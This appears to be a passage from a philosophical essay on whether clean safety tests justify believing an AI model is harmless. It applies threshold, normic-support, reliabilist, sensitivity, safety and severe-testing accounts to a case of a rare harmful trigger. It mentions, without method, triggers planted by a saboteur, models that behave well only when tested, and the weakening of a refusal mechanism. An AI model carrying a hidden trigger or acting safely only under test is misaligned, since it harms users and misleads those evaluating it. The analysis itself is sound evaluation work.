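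Jeffrey answers with a rule for updating on evidence that is itself uncertain. Kyburg concedes that a system could in principle store a probability for every statement without accepting any of the statements. So the objection shows that people need outright beliefs as a convenience, but not that a belief adds anything to the probability behind it. The probabilities are enough for deciding whether to run the service. But a customer who asks whether the model is safe may want a yes or a no, and the developer then needs a rule for when a yes is justified.

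### What the discovery changes

On the threshold view, finding the trigger changes the probability of some beliefs, but a belief loses its justification only if its probability falls below the threshold. The calculation with three harm rates gives these figures.

| Belief | Before testing | After 10,000 harmless answers | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next answer will be harmless | 0.99997 | 0.99999 | 0.99997 |
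| No answer today will be harmful | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| The harm rate is below one in 100,000 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| No answer this year will be harmful | 0.50 | 0.59 | Practically zero |
| The model has no trigger | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0 |

If the threshold for justified belief is 0.95, the discovery doesn't change which of these beliefs are justified. The developer was justified in believing that the next answer would be harmless and still is, and the other four beliefs were never justified. This answers the puzzle about timing for anyone who had concluded from the tests that the model had no trigger. That conclusion was already unjustified the day before the discovery, because its probability was only 0.59 before the discovery reduced it to zero.

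With a probability threshold of 0.85, the tests also justify believing that today will pass without harm and that the harm rate is below one in 100,000. Finding the rare harmful input removes the justification for both beliefs. Losing the second is surprising, because an input that occurs once in a billion queries is consistent with a harm rate below one in 100,000.

The Stanford Encyclopedia has an example with almost the same numbers. Someone thinks that a Ford belongs to Alice with probability 0.6, to Bob with probability 0.3, and to nobody in the office with probability 0.1. If belief requires a probability of at least 0.85, this person believes that Alice or Bob owns the car. If they then learn that Alice doesn't own it, they must lower the probability of that belief from 0.9 to 0.75 and give it up, although Bob may well be the owner. Most of the support for the belief came from the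 possibility that Alice owned the car, just as most of the support for a low harm rate came from the possibility that the model had no trigger.

The threshold view also contradicts the third premise of the argument from the missed failure, which is that evidence cannot justify a claim if the evidence would have been the same had the claim been false. For example, the odds against a lottery ticket are the same whether it wins or loses, but on this view they still justify believing that it will lose.

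On this view, a belief about the service can be justified even without testing. In this example, the probability that the next answer would be harmless was already 0.99997 before any tests. The tests would have mattered to a developer who began with a 60 percent probability that the harm rate was one in ten. Their probability of a harmless next answer would have started at no more than 0.94, and the 10,000 harmless answers would have raised it above 0.95.

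## If a failure must call for explanation: the normic support view

The bus case suggested that a witness's testimony can justify a belief when statistics that make it equally probable do not. Martin Smith gives a similar example in *Between Probability and Certainty*, in which 100 people attend a concert but the organisers sold only one ticket. Joe was there, so the probability that he is a gatecrasher is 0.99, but most people would be more willing to accuse him on the word of a witness who saw him climb the fence than on the statistics alone.

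Smith explains the difference by what an error would involve. If Joe turns out to be the one person who paid, nothing odd has happened, because somebody paid and it could as easily have been Joe as anyone else. If he turns out to be innocent despite the testimony, there must be an explanation for the witness's mistake. Perhaps she lied, or saw someone who looked like him. Evidence gives a claim *normic support* if, given that evidence, the claim's being false would call for a special explanation. On Smith's view, a belief is justified only if the evidence for it gives normic support.

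### Ordering situations by how normal they are

Smith ranks the possible situations that fit the evidence by how much explanation they need, and counts those that need the least as the most normal. Evidence normically supports a claim if the claim is true in all the most normal situations in which the evidence holds. Someone who seems to see a red wall may believe that it is red, because if it were white, something like a hidden red lamp or a hallucination would have to explain why it looks red. In a fair lottery, each ticket wins in some of the most normal situations, so nobody may believe that any particular ticket has lost.

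Something can be normal in this sense without being frequent. Littlejohn and Dutant, in *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality*, quote Smith's example of Tim, who is normally home by six. This can be true even if Tim is often late, as long as something specific delays him each time, such as a breakdown or a meeting.

The ordering lets Smith keep the conjunction rule, because two claims that are each true in all the most normal situations are also both true in all of them. Take the team that was 99.5 percent sure of each of 1,000 verdicts that a kind of query contains no trigger. If a mistake in any verdict would call for a special explanation, the team may believe that all 1,000 are right, although the probability of that is only 0.7 percent. Smith thinks it may well be correct that people can be justified in believing things that are very unlikely on their evidence.

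### Why long odds are not enough

In *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*, Smith argues the point without the conjunction rule, because that rule is itself in dispute. One argument compares two beliefs. Someone who remembers just leaving the car keys on the kitchen table is justified in believing that they are there, and if this person doesn't know it, something has gone wrong, such as a burglar taking the keys. But someone who believes, going only by the odds, that a lottery ticket has lost doesn't know it, even if the ticket has lost and nothing has gone wrong. Smith concludes that a belief is justified only if it would be knowledge in good conditions. McGlynn (2012), in *Justification as ‘Would-Be’ Knowledge*, argues against defining justification this way, but the lottery argument requires only that justified beliefs meet this condition.

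Smith also argues that if a belief is justified, its falsity should be surprising, whereas many improbable events shouldn't surprise anyone. Dice with 12, 10 and 6 sides have a one in 720 probability of landing on 11, 7 and 4, but that result is unremarkable. So is a stranger's lottery ticket winning, since the hand drawing the ticket need only reach a bit further into the barrel. By contrast, something substantial would have to be different for a wall that looks red to be white.

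Smith's remaining argument is less convincing. A ticket holder who overhears a stranger say that the ticket won is immediately justified in believing that it did. Smith infers that the earlier belief that it had lost was not justified, since otherwise the remark would have had to overcome that justification. But the threshold view predicts the same reversal. Suppose there are 10,000 tickets, and strangers name the right winner 99 percent of the time and otherwise name one of the other tickets at random. A false report that this particular ticket won is so rare that the remark raises the probability that it won from one in 10,000 to 99 percent. So the reversal may only reflect the strength of the remark as evidence.

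### What 10,000 harmless answers support

Suppose the developer has only the counts. The test prompts were drawn at random, and a random sample can miss a trigger without any special explanation. The clean result therefore gives no normic support to the no-harm claim. It also gives none to the belief that the next answer will be harmless, because the counts don't make it abnormal for the next query to make the model fail.

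The view seems to rule out believing even some overwhelmingly probable claims. If the model's harm rate were one in 100, the probability of 10,000 harmless answers would be less than one in 10^43. But on Smith's account, even luck that extreme needs no special explanation. From the counts alone, the developer could therefore believe that the harm rate is almost certainly below one in 100, but not that it is below one in 100.

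A developer who understands why the model refuses harmful requests is in a better position. Researchers might trace how the model detects a request for a dangerous dose and how this leads to a refusal, and find the same mechanism in every kind of request they examine. A harmful answer would then mean that something had interfered with the mechanism, much as false testimony means that something went wrong with the witness. The 10,000 harmless answers would serve as a check that the mechanism works in ordinary use. So far, researchers understand only fragments of this process, such as the internal pattern associated with refusing that Angell and colleagues weakened to make a model less safe.

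Perhaps a harmful answer calls for explanation because the developer trained the model to avoid harm. Smith's *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness* discusses a digital scale whose readings vary because of dust, air movements and electrical noise. The scale's function is to measure weight, so a reading that is far off means the scale is not working properly, whatever the cause. This is why someone can justifiably believe that the reading is close to the true weight. A developer could say that any harmful answer is likewise a malfunction. But the maker of a scale knows how its sensor responds to weight. A developer who has only the test counts can't tell whether training produced a model that avoids harm or one that avoids it only on most prompts, and in the second case an occasional harmful answer would not be a malfunction.

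Smith adds that trust of this kind is fragile. Someone can keep it while knowing in general that noise sometimes disrupts scales. But if they learn of a particular random process with an outcome that would throw the reading off, they are no longer justified in believing that the reading is accurate. A model's random choice of words is such a process. If the developer knows that a certain request gets a harmful answer one time in 10,000, they are not justified in believing that the next answer to it will be harmless, even if they understand well why the model usually refuses.

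### Two triggers with the same harm rate

To show how far this goes, Smith imagines a cat in an airtight box. Someone has flipped 100 coins, and if they landed in one specified sequence, lethal gas fills the box. Otherwise the cat goes free. The chance that the cat is dead is about one in 10^30. Smith holds that a person who learns of this arrangement is no longer justified in believing the cat is alive, even without knowing which sequence is lethal, because every sequence is as normal as any other.

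A trigger in an AI model works in much the same way, and at one in a billion it is far more likely to be set off. Unlike coins, users have reasons for what they write. But a person with a sick animal who speaks a rare dialect is not abnormal, so the next user being such a person would need no special explanation. On this view, once the developer knows that the trigger exists, they are not justified in believing that the next answer will be harmless, however rare the trigger is.

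A developer who understood why the model refused harmful requests was justified in believing outright that the next answer would be harmless, until the discovery of the trigger defeated that justification. That justification may return if the developer blocks the trigger and finds out why it worked. A developer who had only the test counts had no such justification to lose.

Suppose the developers of two services both understood why their models usually refuse harmful requests. Each has now found a trigger and blocked it with a filter.

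- **A copying error.** One developer traces the trigger to an accident that corrupted a few training examples. An audit of the other examples finds no damage. The developer allows a 10 percent chance that the audit missed some, and that this created one more trigger with a frequency of one in a billion.
- **Unexplained oddities.** The other developer can't find out why the trigger works. Testers keep finding strings like it, with no pattern to them, and estimate that those still undiscovered make up one query in ten billion.

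In both services, the probability that the next answer is harmful is one in ten billion, which averages one harmful answer every 100 days. The threshold view implies the same verdict for both developers, but Smith's view allows different ones. After the copying error, a harmful answer would mean that the accident had done further damage that the audit missed, and that would need its own explanation. The developer may therefore believe that the next answer will be harmless. The developer with the unexplained oddities knows that there are more of them, and one could turn up next without any special explanation. This developer may believe only that the next answer will almost certainly be harmless.

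Knowing the cause does not always help. If a saboteur planted the trigger, a second planted string would need little further explanation, since the saboteur had the same opportunity to plant it. The developer would have to rule out a second string before trusting the model again.

### Statistics that call for explanation

The distinction between counts and reasons may be less sharp than Smith needs. Blome-Tillmann, in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, points out that climate change threatens 98 percent of insects but not the bark beetle. The beetle's being an exception calls for an explanation, so by Smith's definition the statistic normically supports the false claim that the bark beetle is under threat. The statistic would not give this support for an insect picked at random, because happening to pick a safe one needs no explanation.

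Blome-Tillmann applies this idea to a court case. Of the 1,000 spectators at a bullfight, 300 paid, and anonymous protesters have put out flyers claiming responsibility for the gatecrashing. Luis, a 22-year-old political science student, was there. Surveys show that 86 percent of people aged 20 to 25 disapprove of bullfighting, as do 83 percent of people with a background like his in the social sciences or humanities. If Luis paid, his attendance calls for an explanation, perhaps that his sister was performing. The evidence therefore seems to give normic support to the claim that he gatecrashed, but no court should find against him on statistics like these.

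The same problem affects the developer. A harmful answer to a cooking question looks like the bark beetle, because nearly all cooking questions get harmless answers and one wonders why this one didn't. The same answer looks like a random pick when it is described as the answer to one of the day's 100 million queries. A defender of Smith can reply that the bark beetle is puzzling only because people know that insects share much of the biology that puts them at risk, so the statistic alone doesn't make it puzzling. By this reasoning, a clean record on cooking questions gives normic support only if the developer also knows that the model handles them all in the same way. The reply works less well for Luis. There the defender has to say that a family tradition or an unusual taste is an ordinary explanation, not a special one, and Smith explains that distinction mainly through examples.

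Belkoniene (2019) argues in *Normalcy, Understanding and the Problem of Statistical Evidence* that Smith's cases favor a different account, which ties justification more directly to explanation. Such an account might be more favorable to the clean result, because a low harm rate would explain 10,000 harmless answers and a high one would not.

### One known mistake among many

Littlejohn and Dutant describe a patient who reads out a long series of clearly visible letters. The eye doctor then says that the patient made exactly one mistake, but not where. The patient still seems justified in believing that each letter is what it looked like, and in believing the doctor. But these beliefs can't all be true, and on Smith's view justified beliefs must all be true together in the most normal situations. Smith could say that some of the beliefs about the letters keep their support and others lose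 it, for reasons the patient can't detect. Otherwise he has to say that the patient isn't justified in believing anything about any particular letter.

The reviewers who read the developer's 10,000 answers could end up in the same position. If a reliable auditor told them they had overlooked one harmful answer, they could no longer believe of any particular answer that it was harmless. They could still believe that all but one were harmless. Littlejohn and Dutant accept that this makes the result less sceptical than it first seems, but they think it is still too sceptical. Suppose a judge learns that exactly one conviction in a long career was mistaken. If punishing someone requires a justified belief in their guilt, the judge would have to release every prisoner. Convictions based on good testimony would then be no better than convictions based on statistics, although Smith set out to explain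 why they are better.

They also object that the view permits beliefs such as "the wall is red, but I don't know that it is". Evidence can normically support a claim without supporting the further claim that one knows it. By Smith's rules, the evidence then still supports the claim after one learns that one doesn't know it, so one may believe both.

Littlejohn and Dutant propose making normality a condition on knowledge instead. A person knows something if they believe it on a basis that would lead them only to true beliefs in every situation at least as normal as the actual one. In one version, a belief is justified if it is sufficiently probable that the person is in a position to know it. A ticket holder who has only the odds is never in that position, so lottery beliefs stay unjustified. Littlejohn and Dutant intend the patient to keep the belief about each letter, but whether that works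 depends on details they leave open about how situations are ranked by normality. If a mistake about one letter is exactly as normal as a mistake about any other, the patient may not know any of them.

### Unlikely mistakes or excusable ones

Another attraction of Smith's view is that a believer with normic support has an excuse if the belief turns out false, because something must have interfered. The blog post *Justification and Explanatory Normalcy* (2013) objects that in a high-stakes decision it is better for a mistake to be unlikely than excusable. Suppose a developer must choose between two models. They have a good explanation of why the first refuses harmful requests, but the explanation could be wrong, so they put the chance that its next answer is harmful at one in a million. They know the second only from an enormous number of tests, and put the chance at one in a billion. At 100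 million answers a day, they should expect about 100 harmful answers a day from the first model and about one every ten days from the second. Yet Smith's view may justify believing that the next answer will be harmless only for the first model, even though its next answer is a thousand times more likely to be harmful.

Smith can agree that the developer should run the other model, because the view is about outright belief and leaves the developer free to assign probabilities and act on them. Smith also accepts that when the stakes are high, it may be irrational to take a claim for granted even if one is justified in believing it. This answers the objection, but it means a justified belief that a model is safe may be no guide to whether anyone should use it. The blog post leans towards doing without outright belief, as Jeffrey does.

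### Random sequences

If someone is about to flip 100 fair coins, it seems reasonable to believe that the coins won't all land heads. Yet 100 heads is as probable as any particular irregular sequence, and it seems unreasonable to rule out one of those. The threshold view allows a person to rule out each sequence, while Smith's view doesn't allow them to rule out any, even 100 heads. On a third view, they may believe that the number of heads will be near the average, say between 42 and 58, which has a probability of over 90 percent.

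The philosophers Jeremy Goodman and Bernhard Salow take this middle position. Their paper *Epistemology Normalized* (2022) describes a bag with two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone picks a coin without looking, flips it 100 times and gets 100 heads. Surely this person can now believe the coin has two heads. Smith's view doesn't allow this, because a fair coin could land heads 100 times without any special explanation. Goodman and Salow think this consequence threatens science as well, since people also learn laws of nature from repeated observations. Smith denies that the coin is a good model of how people come to believe in laws, but leaves the argument for another occasion.

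However, the coin is a good model of a clean test result, with 10,000 harmless answers in place of 100 heads. Even if the normic support view is right about lottery tickets, it is too strict for judging tests, because under it the developer cannot conclude from those answers that the harm rate is below one in 100.

### Tying normality to probability

In *Knowledge from Probability*, Goodman and Salow (2021) define normality relative to a question and count more probable answers as more normal. An answer is ruled out if it and all the answers no more probable than it have a total probability of at most 1 − t, where t is a chosen threshold. A person may believe that one of the remaining answers is true. Such a belief always has a probability of at least t, and beliefs about the same question can be conjoined safely. *Epistemology Normalized* treats this definition as one of two options and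 doesn't choose between them.

In a lottery, the answers to "which ticket won?" are all equally probable, so a person can't rule any of them out. But relative to the question "did ticket 47 win?", they may believe it didn't. Goodman and Salow recognise that yes-or-no questions may make knowledge too easy, and that this could be a reason to deny that any context calls for them.

Suppose the developer's threshold is 0.95. After the discovery, the probabilities were 0.73 for a harm rate of one in a billion and 0.27 for one in 10,000.

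| Question | What the developer may believe |
|---|---|
| Will the next answer be harmful? | No |
| What is the harm rate? | One in a billion or one in 10,000 |
| How many harmful answers will there be today? | None, one, two, or roughly 9,870 to 10,130 |
| Which exact text will the next user send? | Nothing that excludes the trigger, if texts at least as rare make up more than 5 percent of queries |

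On this account, the developer is still justified after the discovery in believing that the next answer will be harmless, but only relative to a question directly about that answer. A clean result can also justify believing that a harm rate is low, if it makes high rates improbable enough. The developer who traced a copying error and the one with unexplained oddities get the same verdict about the next answer, because their probabilities are the same.

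Smith mainly objects that irrelevant facts can change the question. Suppose each of the 100 coins has a yellow dot on one side, heads on some coins and tails on others. A person who learns of the dots has as much reason to expect between 42 and 58 dots facing up as between 42 and 58 heads. The dots don't affect how the coins land, but bringing them into the question changes what the person may believe about the coins. Goodman and Salow can accept this, since they hold that what people can truly say about their beliefs depends on the question at issue.

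Smith replies that actions do not depend on the question in this way. Suppose a lottery assigns a sequence of coin flips to each ticket. If the question is how many heads there will be, the holder of a ticket with 59 heads can rationally believe that it will lose, but can't rationally believe this of a friend's ticket with 58. The holder would then have a reason to offer the friend money for a swap, although both tickets have the same chance of winning. The developer's decision to run the service is also a single decision, which can't be rational relative to "will the next answer be harmful?" and irrational relative to "which text will the next user send?" The developer therefore has to base it on the probabilities and the severity of the harm.

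## If the method must be reliable or would have caught the error

The threshold view and Smith's view concern how the evidence bears on the claim. Other philosophers look at how often the method behind the belief leads to true beliefs, or at what it would have led someone to believe if the claim had been false. *Reliabilism* is mainly an account of justified belief. *Sensitivity* and *modal safety* are usually conditions on knowledge, so a belief can fail them and still be justified. *Severe testing* comes from the philosophy of statistics and concerns when a test result is evidence for a claim, whatever anyone believes.

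### Methods that mostly yield true beliefs

Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that produces mostly true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that the required share of true beliefs is vague but well above one half. Perception and careful reasoning meet this standard, but wishful thinking does not. The believer doesn't need to know how reliable the process is.

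The developer draws 10,000 random prompts and believes some claim about the model if no answer is harmful. This method is very unreliable if the claim is that the model has no trigger, because AISI's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. It is reliable for the claim that the harm rate is below one in 1,000, because a model at or above that rate passes at most about once in 22,000 tests. If models below that rate nearly always passed, more than 99 percent of the beliefs formed after a clean result would be true, even if only one tested model in 100 were below it.

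So a developer who inferred from the tests that there was no trigger was never justified, as on the threshold view, but here the reason is that the method was always unreliable.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends reliabilism to algorithms, arguing that people are justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it. Durán holds that establishing reliability takes sound scientific practice and scrutiny by other experts as well as a good score. One research team trained a program on about 1,850 identity photos, and it distinguished convicted or wanted people from others with about 95 percent accuracy. Durán denies that this justifies believing that anyone is a criminal, partly because designers can manufacture high accuracy through their choice of data and settings. By this standard, the clean test result is only part of the evidence the developer needs.

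Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, also answers Paul Humphreys, who argues that egregious errors count against an algorithm's reliability however rare they are. A trigger that kills someone every ten days is certainly egregious, but the gravity of the harm does not make the next answer more likely to be harmful, and the expected-harm claim already accounts for that gravity. An error's strangeness, unlike its gravity, can be a reason to expect other errors, because a strange enough error means that the model must work differently from how the developer thought.

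### The generality problem

Only a type of process has a success rate, and every individual process belongs to many types. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. Smith is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. Smith is also judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window glass), which people usually do badly. Conee and Feldman call reliabilism "radically incomplete" until reliabilists say which type's success rate counts.

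Suppose the next query is the trigger. The developer has not seen it and believes the answer will be harmless. If the trigger is the model's only fault and makes up one in 100 veterinary questions in a rare dialect, the developer's method has at least three success rates, depending on which queries are counted.

| Description of the method | Share of such beliefs that are true |
|---|---|
| Trusting the model on any query after 10,000 harmless answers | 99.9999999% |
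| Trusting it on veterinary questions in a rare dialect | 99% |
| Trusting it on this exact text | 0% |

A seemingly more careful method is to trust models on inputs like those sampled, but its reliability depends on what makes inputs alike. If they only need to share a topic, a cooking question that contains a secret string is like hundreds of prompts in the sample, and a developer following the method would trust the model on it. If they must share everything that affects the answer, the question is unlike anything in the sample, and the developer has no tested method for it.

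The same difficulty affects confidence limits. The company that tested 100,000 equally bad models was right in about 96 percent of cases if its method was to calculate an upper limit from each test, but it was always wrong if its method was to infer a low rate from a clean result.

Conee and Feldman require a general rule for choosing the type, rather than choosing it case by case to get the desired verdict. The rule must also give plausible verdicts and not bring in the quality of the believer's evidence under another name. They consider the prospects of finding such a rule "worse than bleak". Two of the replies described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy give opposite verdicts on the developer.

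James Beebe would narrow the type of method until dividing it further made no difference to how often it succeeds. In the example, the text of the query settles whether the answer is harmful. One division therefore separates the trigger, on which the belief is always false, from all other queries, on which it is always true. A belief would then be justified exactly when it is true. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson object that Beebe's rule either has this result or fails to pick out a single type.

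Jack Lyons would describe the method using only what affects the believer's own mental processing. If a developer cannot see the query, its contents do not affect how they reason, so their belief about the trigger is justified even though it is false. This seems the better verdict. Lyons's view also allows the method to change if the developer reads the query, notices the unfamiliar dialect and starts to reason differently.

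Juan Comesaña replies that other theories of justified belief face the problem too, because any such theory has to say what a given belief is based on. The threshold view faced a similar choice when the developer had to pick a class of queries from which to take a probability, but the developer could use whatever they knew about the query to narrow the class. A reliabilist who did the same would be close to judging beliefs by their evidence.

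Reliabilists also need an account of defeat. Goldman suggested that a belief loses its justification if the believer has another reliable process available and would give up the belief by using it. Reading a report of the trigger is a reliable process that would lead the developer to give up the belief that no trigger exists, but not the belief that the harm rate is below one in 1,000. Working out the chance that 10,000 prompts would miss a very rare trigger would also lead the developer to give up the first belief, and the developer could have done this before the tests. On Goldman's suggestion, the belief that there was no trigger therefore had a defeater from the beginning. Critics have found counterexamples to the suggestion as a general account, but it fits this case well.

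### Sensitivity

In 1981, Robert Nozick proposed that knowledge requires sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false. Philosophers usually assess this by considering *possible worlds*, which are ways things could have been. They take the worlds where the claim is false, pick out those most like the actual world, and ask whether the person still believes the claim there.

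In the example, the belief that the model has no trigger is false, so nobody knows it. Suppose another developer got the same clean result from a model that has no trigger. The smallest change that would make this second developer's belief false is presumably adding one very rare trigger. The 10,000 prompts would almost certainly have missed it and the developer would still have believed the model had none, so the belief is true but not sensitive.

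The belief that the harm rate is below one in 1,000 does much better. If it were false, the sample would almost always have contained a harmful answer, and the developer would have given the belief up. The belief is still not quite sensitive, because in some of the closest worlds where it is false, the sample happens to contain no harmful answer. With a limit of one in 10,000, the developer would have kept the false belief 37 percent of the time.

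All this assumes that a worse model would also have done worse in the tests. If a model with a high rate of harmful outputs would most likely have been one that behaved well only when tested, the developer would have held the belief whether or not it was true.

That possibility leads to the best-known objection to sensitivity. If the harm rate is below one in 1,000, then the model is not harming one user in 100 while appearing safe in tests. The developer's belief in the first claim is nearly sensitive, but their belief in the second is not sensitive at all, because a model that was harmful but appeared safe in tests would have produced the same clean result. If near-sensitivity were enough for knowledge, the developer would know that the rate is low without knowing something that obviously follows from it.

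The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* gives an everyday version, in which someone knows that they are in a coffee shop without knowing that they aren't at home in bed dreaming of one. Most epistemologists find this consequence deeply problematic or even absurd. Defenders of sensitivity accept it because they think people cannot know that such sceptical stories are false.

Jonathan Vogel objects that people know some things even though their beliefs fail the sensitivity condition. In his example, 72 golfers play a difficult 240-yard hole at the Masters. A spectator surely knows beforehand that they will not all make a hole-in-one, but would still believe this if they were all going to. Beliefs about the future often have this feature. The developer's belief that the next answer will be harmless is not sensitive, because the developer would still hold it if the next user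 were about to send the trigger. The belief that at least one of tomorrow's 100 million answers will be harmless is not sensitive either, yet the developer surely knows that one will be. Sensitivity is therefore more useful for judging what a test can reveal than for judging what a person can know.

### Modal safety

Problems like these led Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard to replace sensitivity with modal safety. A belief is modally safe if it could not easily have been false, meaning that it is true in the nearby worlds where the person forms it in the same way. Whether the belief that the next answer will be harmless is modally safe depends on whether the next user sends the trigger in any of those worlds.

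An improbable world can still be close. Ochoa (2025), in *Safety, Lotteries, and Failures of the Imagination*, explains that however long the odds, a lottery ticket would win if just a couple of different balls came out of the drum. Similarly, someone sends the veterinary trigger about every ten days, and that person could easily have sent it a little earlier and been the next user. Suppose instead that the trigger were a long random string, known only to a saboteur who has since died. Something extraordinary would have to happen for the next user to type it, so that world is distant. It would become close if someone found the string and published it.

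Philosophers also disagree about how many errors in nearby possible worlds rule out knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a belief *strongly safe* if it is true in all the closest worlds where the person holds it, and *weakly safe* if it is true in the overwhelming majority of nearby ones. With the veterinary trigger, the belief about the next answer is weakly safe but not strongly safe. If weak safety were enough for knowledge, lottery ticket holders could also know that their tickets will lose, which many philosophers deny. Pritchard therefore came to require that a belief be true in most nearby worlds and in all the very close ones.

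Dodd argues in *Safety, Skepticism, and Lotteries* that any version of the safety condition strict enough to explain why lottery ticket holders don't know they will lose also leads to scepticism. If one user in a billion is enough to make a belief unsafe, a rare hardware fault that could have corrupted the test log may be enough too. In that case, the developer would not even know the test results.

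Ochoa makes the opposite objection, that some lottery beliefs are modally safe but do not seem to be knowledge. An intergalactic federation draws a winning number with as many digits as it has planets. Each planet selects one digit by a vast process that takes nearly 5,000 years. One planet grows fungus on platforms of 16,000 square kilometres until a patch looks like a digit. Annie's ticket differs from the winning number in every digit, so it could have won only if every planet had produced a different result. A world where that happened is extremely distant, so Annie's belief that she has lost is modally safe. Yet she has only the odds to go on, like the holder of an ordinary ticket.

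Moving the boundary between near and distant worlds would not solve the problem. Annie knows that her ticket is in the drawer where she put it, although her boyfriend could have swapped it for a copy. If she knows this, the world in which he swapped it is too distant to matter, and the world in which she wins is far more distant. Ochoa adapts the story to versions of the condition that also consider other beliefs Annie could have formed in the same way, or other people's beliefs, and argues that with enough imagination someone can adapt it to any further version.

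Changing all the digits would take a separate change on every planet, even if a tiny change early on might have sent the fungus in another direction and changed one of them. Ochoa allows that the argument might not apply to a narrower notion of similarity, limited to what is relevant to knowledge, but thinks that defenders of that notion would first have to specify it.

A developer could be in Annie's position. Suppose an inspector reports that one of the million models in service is dangerous but does not know which one. Suppose also that any given safe model would have turned out dangerous only if its training had been very different throughout. The developer's belief that its model is not the dangerous one is modally safe if true, but the developer's only evidence for it is the odds.

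### Modal safety in machine learning

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) accepts that a reliable model can justify belief in its outputs, but argues that trusting the model requires being in a position to know that they are correct. One model trained to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays from two collections relied partly on how much space there was above the patient's shoulders, and a model like this may often be right for the wrong reason.

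Vandenburgh warns against measuring the distance between worlds by the distance between inputs. A world where a patient stood a few centimetres lower is close, even though nearly every pixel of the X-ray might be different. A world where a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's is distant, even though the model would receive the same input as it did for the sick patient. So a developer who trusts a model on inputs "like those sampled" can't tell just by comparing texts how easily the model could have gone wrong.

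Vandenburgh suggests that the nearby worlds include every possibility whose probability is above some threshold. For example, a detector might mistake SARS, a related disease, for Covid-19. Where SARS is very rare, this hardly matters. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even correct diagnoses of Covid-19 are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead. Vandenburgh treats deliberate attacks the same way. Users can still have knowledge from a model that could be fooled, as long as attacks are unlikely where they use it. Keeping attackers away from the model can therefore be as good as making it resistant to them.

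With any plausible threshold, a trigger that occurs once in a billion queries does not prevent the developer from knowing that the next answer will be harmless. Publishing the trigger might prevent this, since at 100,000 uses a day it would make up one query in 1,000. But with a threshold, people can also know that their tickets in a large enough lottery will lose, which removes one of the main reasons for adopting modal safety.

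Vandenburgh's *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge* avoids this by adding a requirement about causes. A person may ignore a possible error if it would require an improbable failure in the causal link between the fact and the evidence, and if no such failure has occurred. If the belief's truth depends on something with no causal link to the evidence, the person may not ignore any possibility, however improbable. The odds of a lottery have no causal link to which ticket wins, so ticket holders do not know they have lost.

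By this standard, the developer does not know that the next answer will be harmless, because the test results have no causal link to what the next user will type. But the model's harm rate did help cause those results. A harm rate of one in 1,000 would have gone unnoticed only if the sample were extremely lucky, and the developer may set that possibility aside. So if the tests were sound, the developer can know that the harm rate is below one in 1,000.

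The causal requirement also rules out as knowledge beliefs that are modally safe but based on poor evidence. Vandenburgh mentions a broken thermometer that a hidden helper always sets to the right temperature. Someone who reads it could not easily be wrong about the temperature but does not know it. Suppose a chatbot can only reply with one of 50 harmless messages, and a developer who doesn't know this tries ten prompts and concludes that it has no triggers. The developer's belief could not easily have been false, but the ten prompts do not justify it.

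### Severe tests

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo is concerned more with evidence for scientific claims than with states of mind. She holds that there is evidence for a claim C only to the extent that C has passed "a test that would probably have found C flawed, just if it is" (Mayo 2024). A test's *severity* is the probability that it would have found the flaw. For an evaluation of 10,000 samples, the developer can calculate severity as 1 − (1 − p)^10,000, where p is the harm rate.

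| Harm rate | Chance that 10,000 prompts reveal at least one harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.99995 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 0.95 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.63 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.095 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001 |

Since higher rates are easier to detect, each figure is also the severity with which the clean result tests the claim that the harm rate is below the rate beside it. The clean result is an excellent test of the claim that the rate is below one in 1,000, a mediocre test for one in 10,000 and practically no test for one in a billion. The claim that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, the limit from the zero-failure calculation, passes with a severity of 0.95.

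*Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) quotes a negative version of Mayo's principle: if a method was practically incapable of finding flaws in a claim, its agreement with the claim is poor evidence. This is a more careful form of the third premise in the argument from the missed failure. With this premise, the argument succeeds against anyone who inferred from the clean result that the model had no triggers, but it fails against the claim that the harm rate is below one in 1,000, because the tests would very probably have found a harmful output if the rate had been one in 1,000 or higher.

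Severity depends on the whole procedure, including any results the developer leaves out. Suppose the developer draws ten separate samples of 10,000 prompts and reports only a clean one. A model with a harm rate of one in 10,000 would produce at least one clean sample 99 percent of the time, so the severity falls from 0.63 for a single sample to 0.01. Severity also falls if reviewers miss harmful answers. If they overlook half of them, a single sample has a 39 percent chance of exposing that model instead of 63 percent.

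A well-tested claim need not be probable. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) treats being well tested and being probable as different goals, and thinks that confusing them explains many disputes about statistics. Before any testing, the developer put the probability that the next answer would be harmless at 0.99997, which was enough on the threshold view. By Mayo's standard, an untested claim has no evidence behind it, however probable it is. Conversely, the company's claims about the models that passed by luck had a severity of 0.95, but all were false.

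Severe tests mainly support narrow claims about the conditions in which they took place. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) reports an objection to combining these into larger claims. If a larger claim passes only when all its parts pass, adding parts makes it less likely to pass. Suppose the developer tests 20 kinds of query with 10,000 prompts each, and the true harm rate is one in 100,000 for every kind. Each kind has about a 90 percent chance of a clean result, but the chance that all 20 are clean is only 14 percent. A developer who insisted on 20 clean results would usually fail to establish that every rate was below one in 1,000, even though it was true. Testing more prompts and allowing for a few failures would help.

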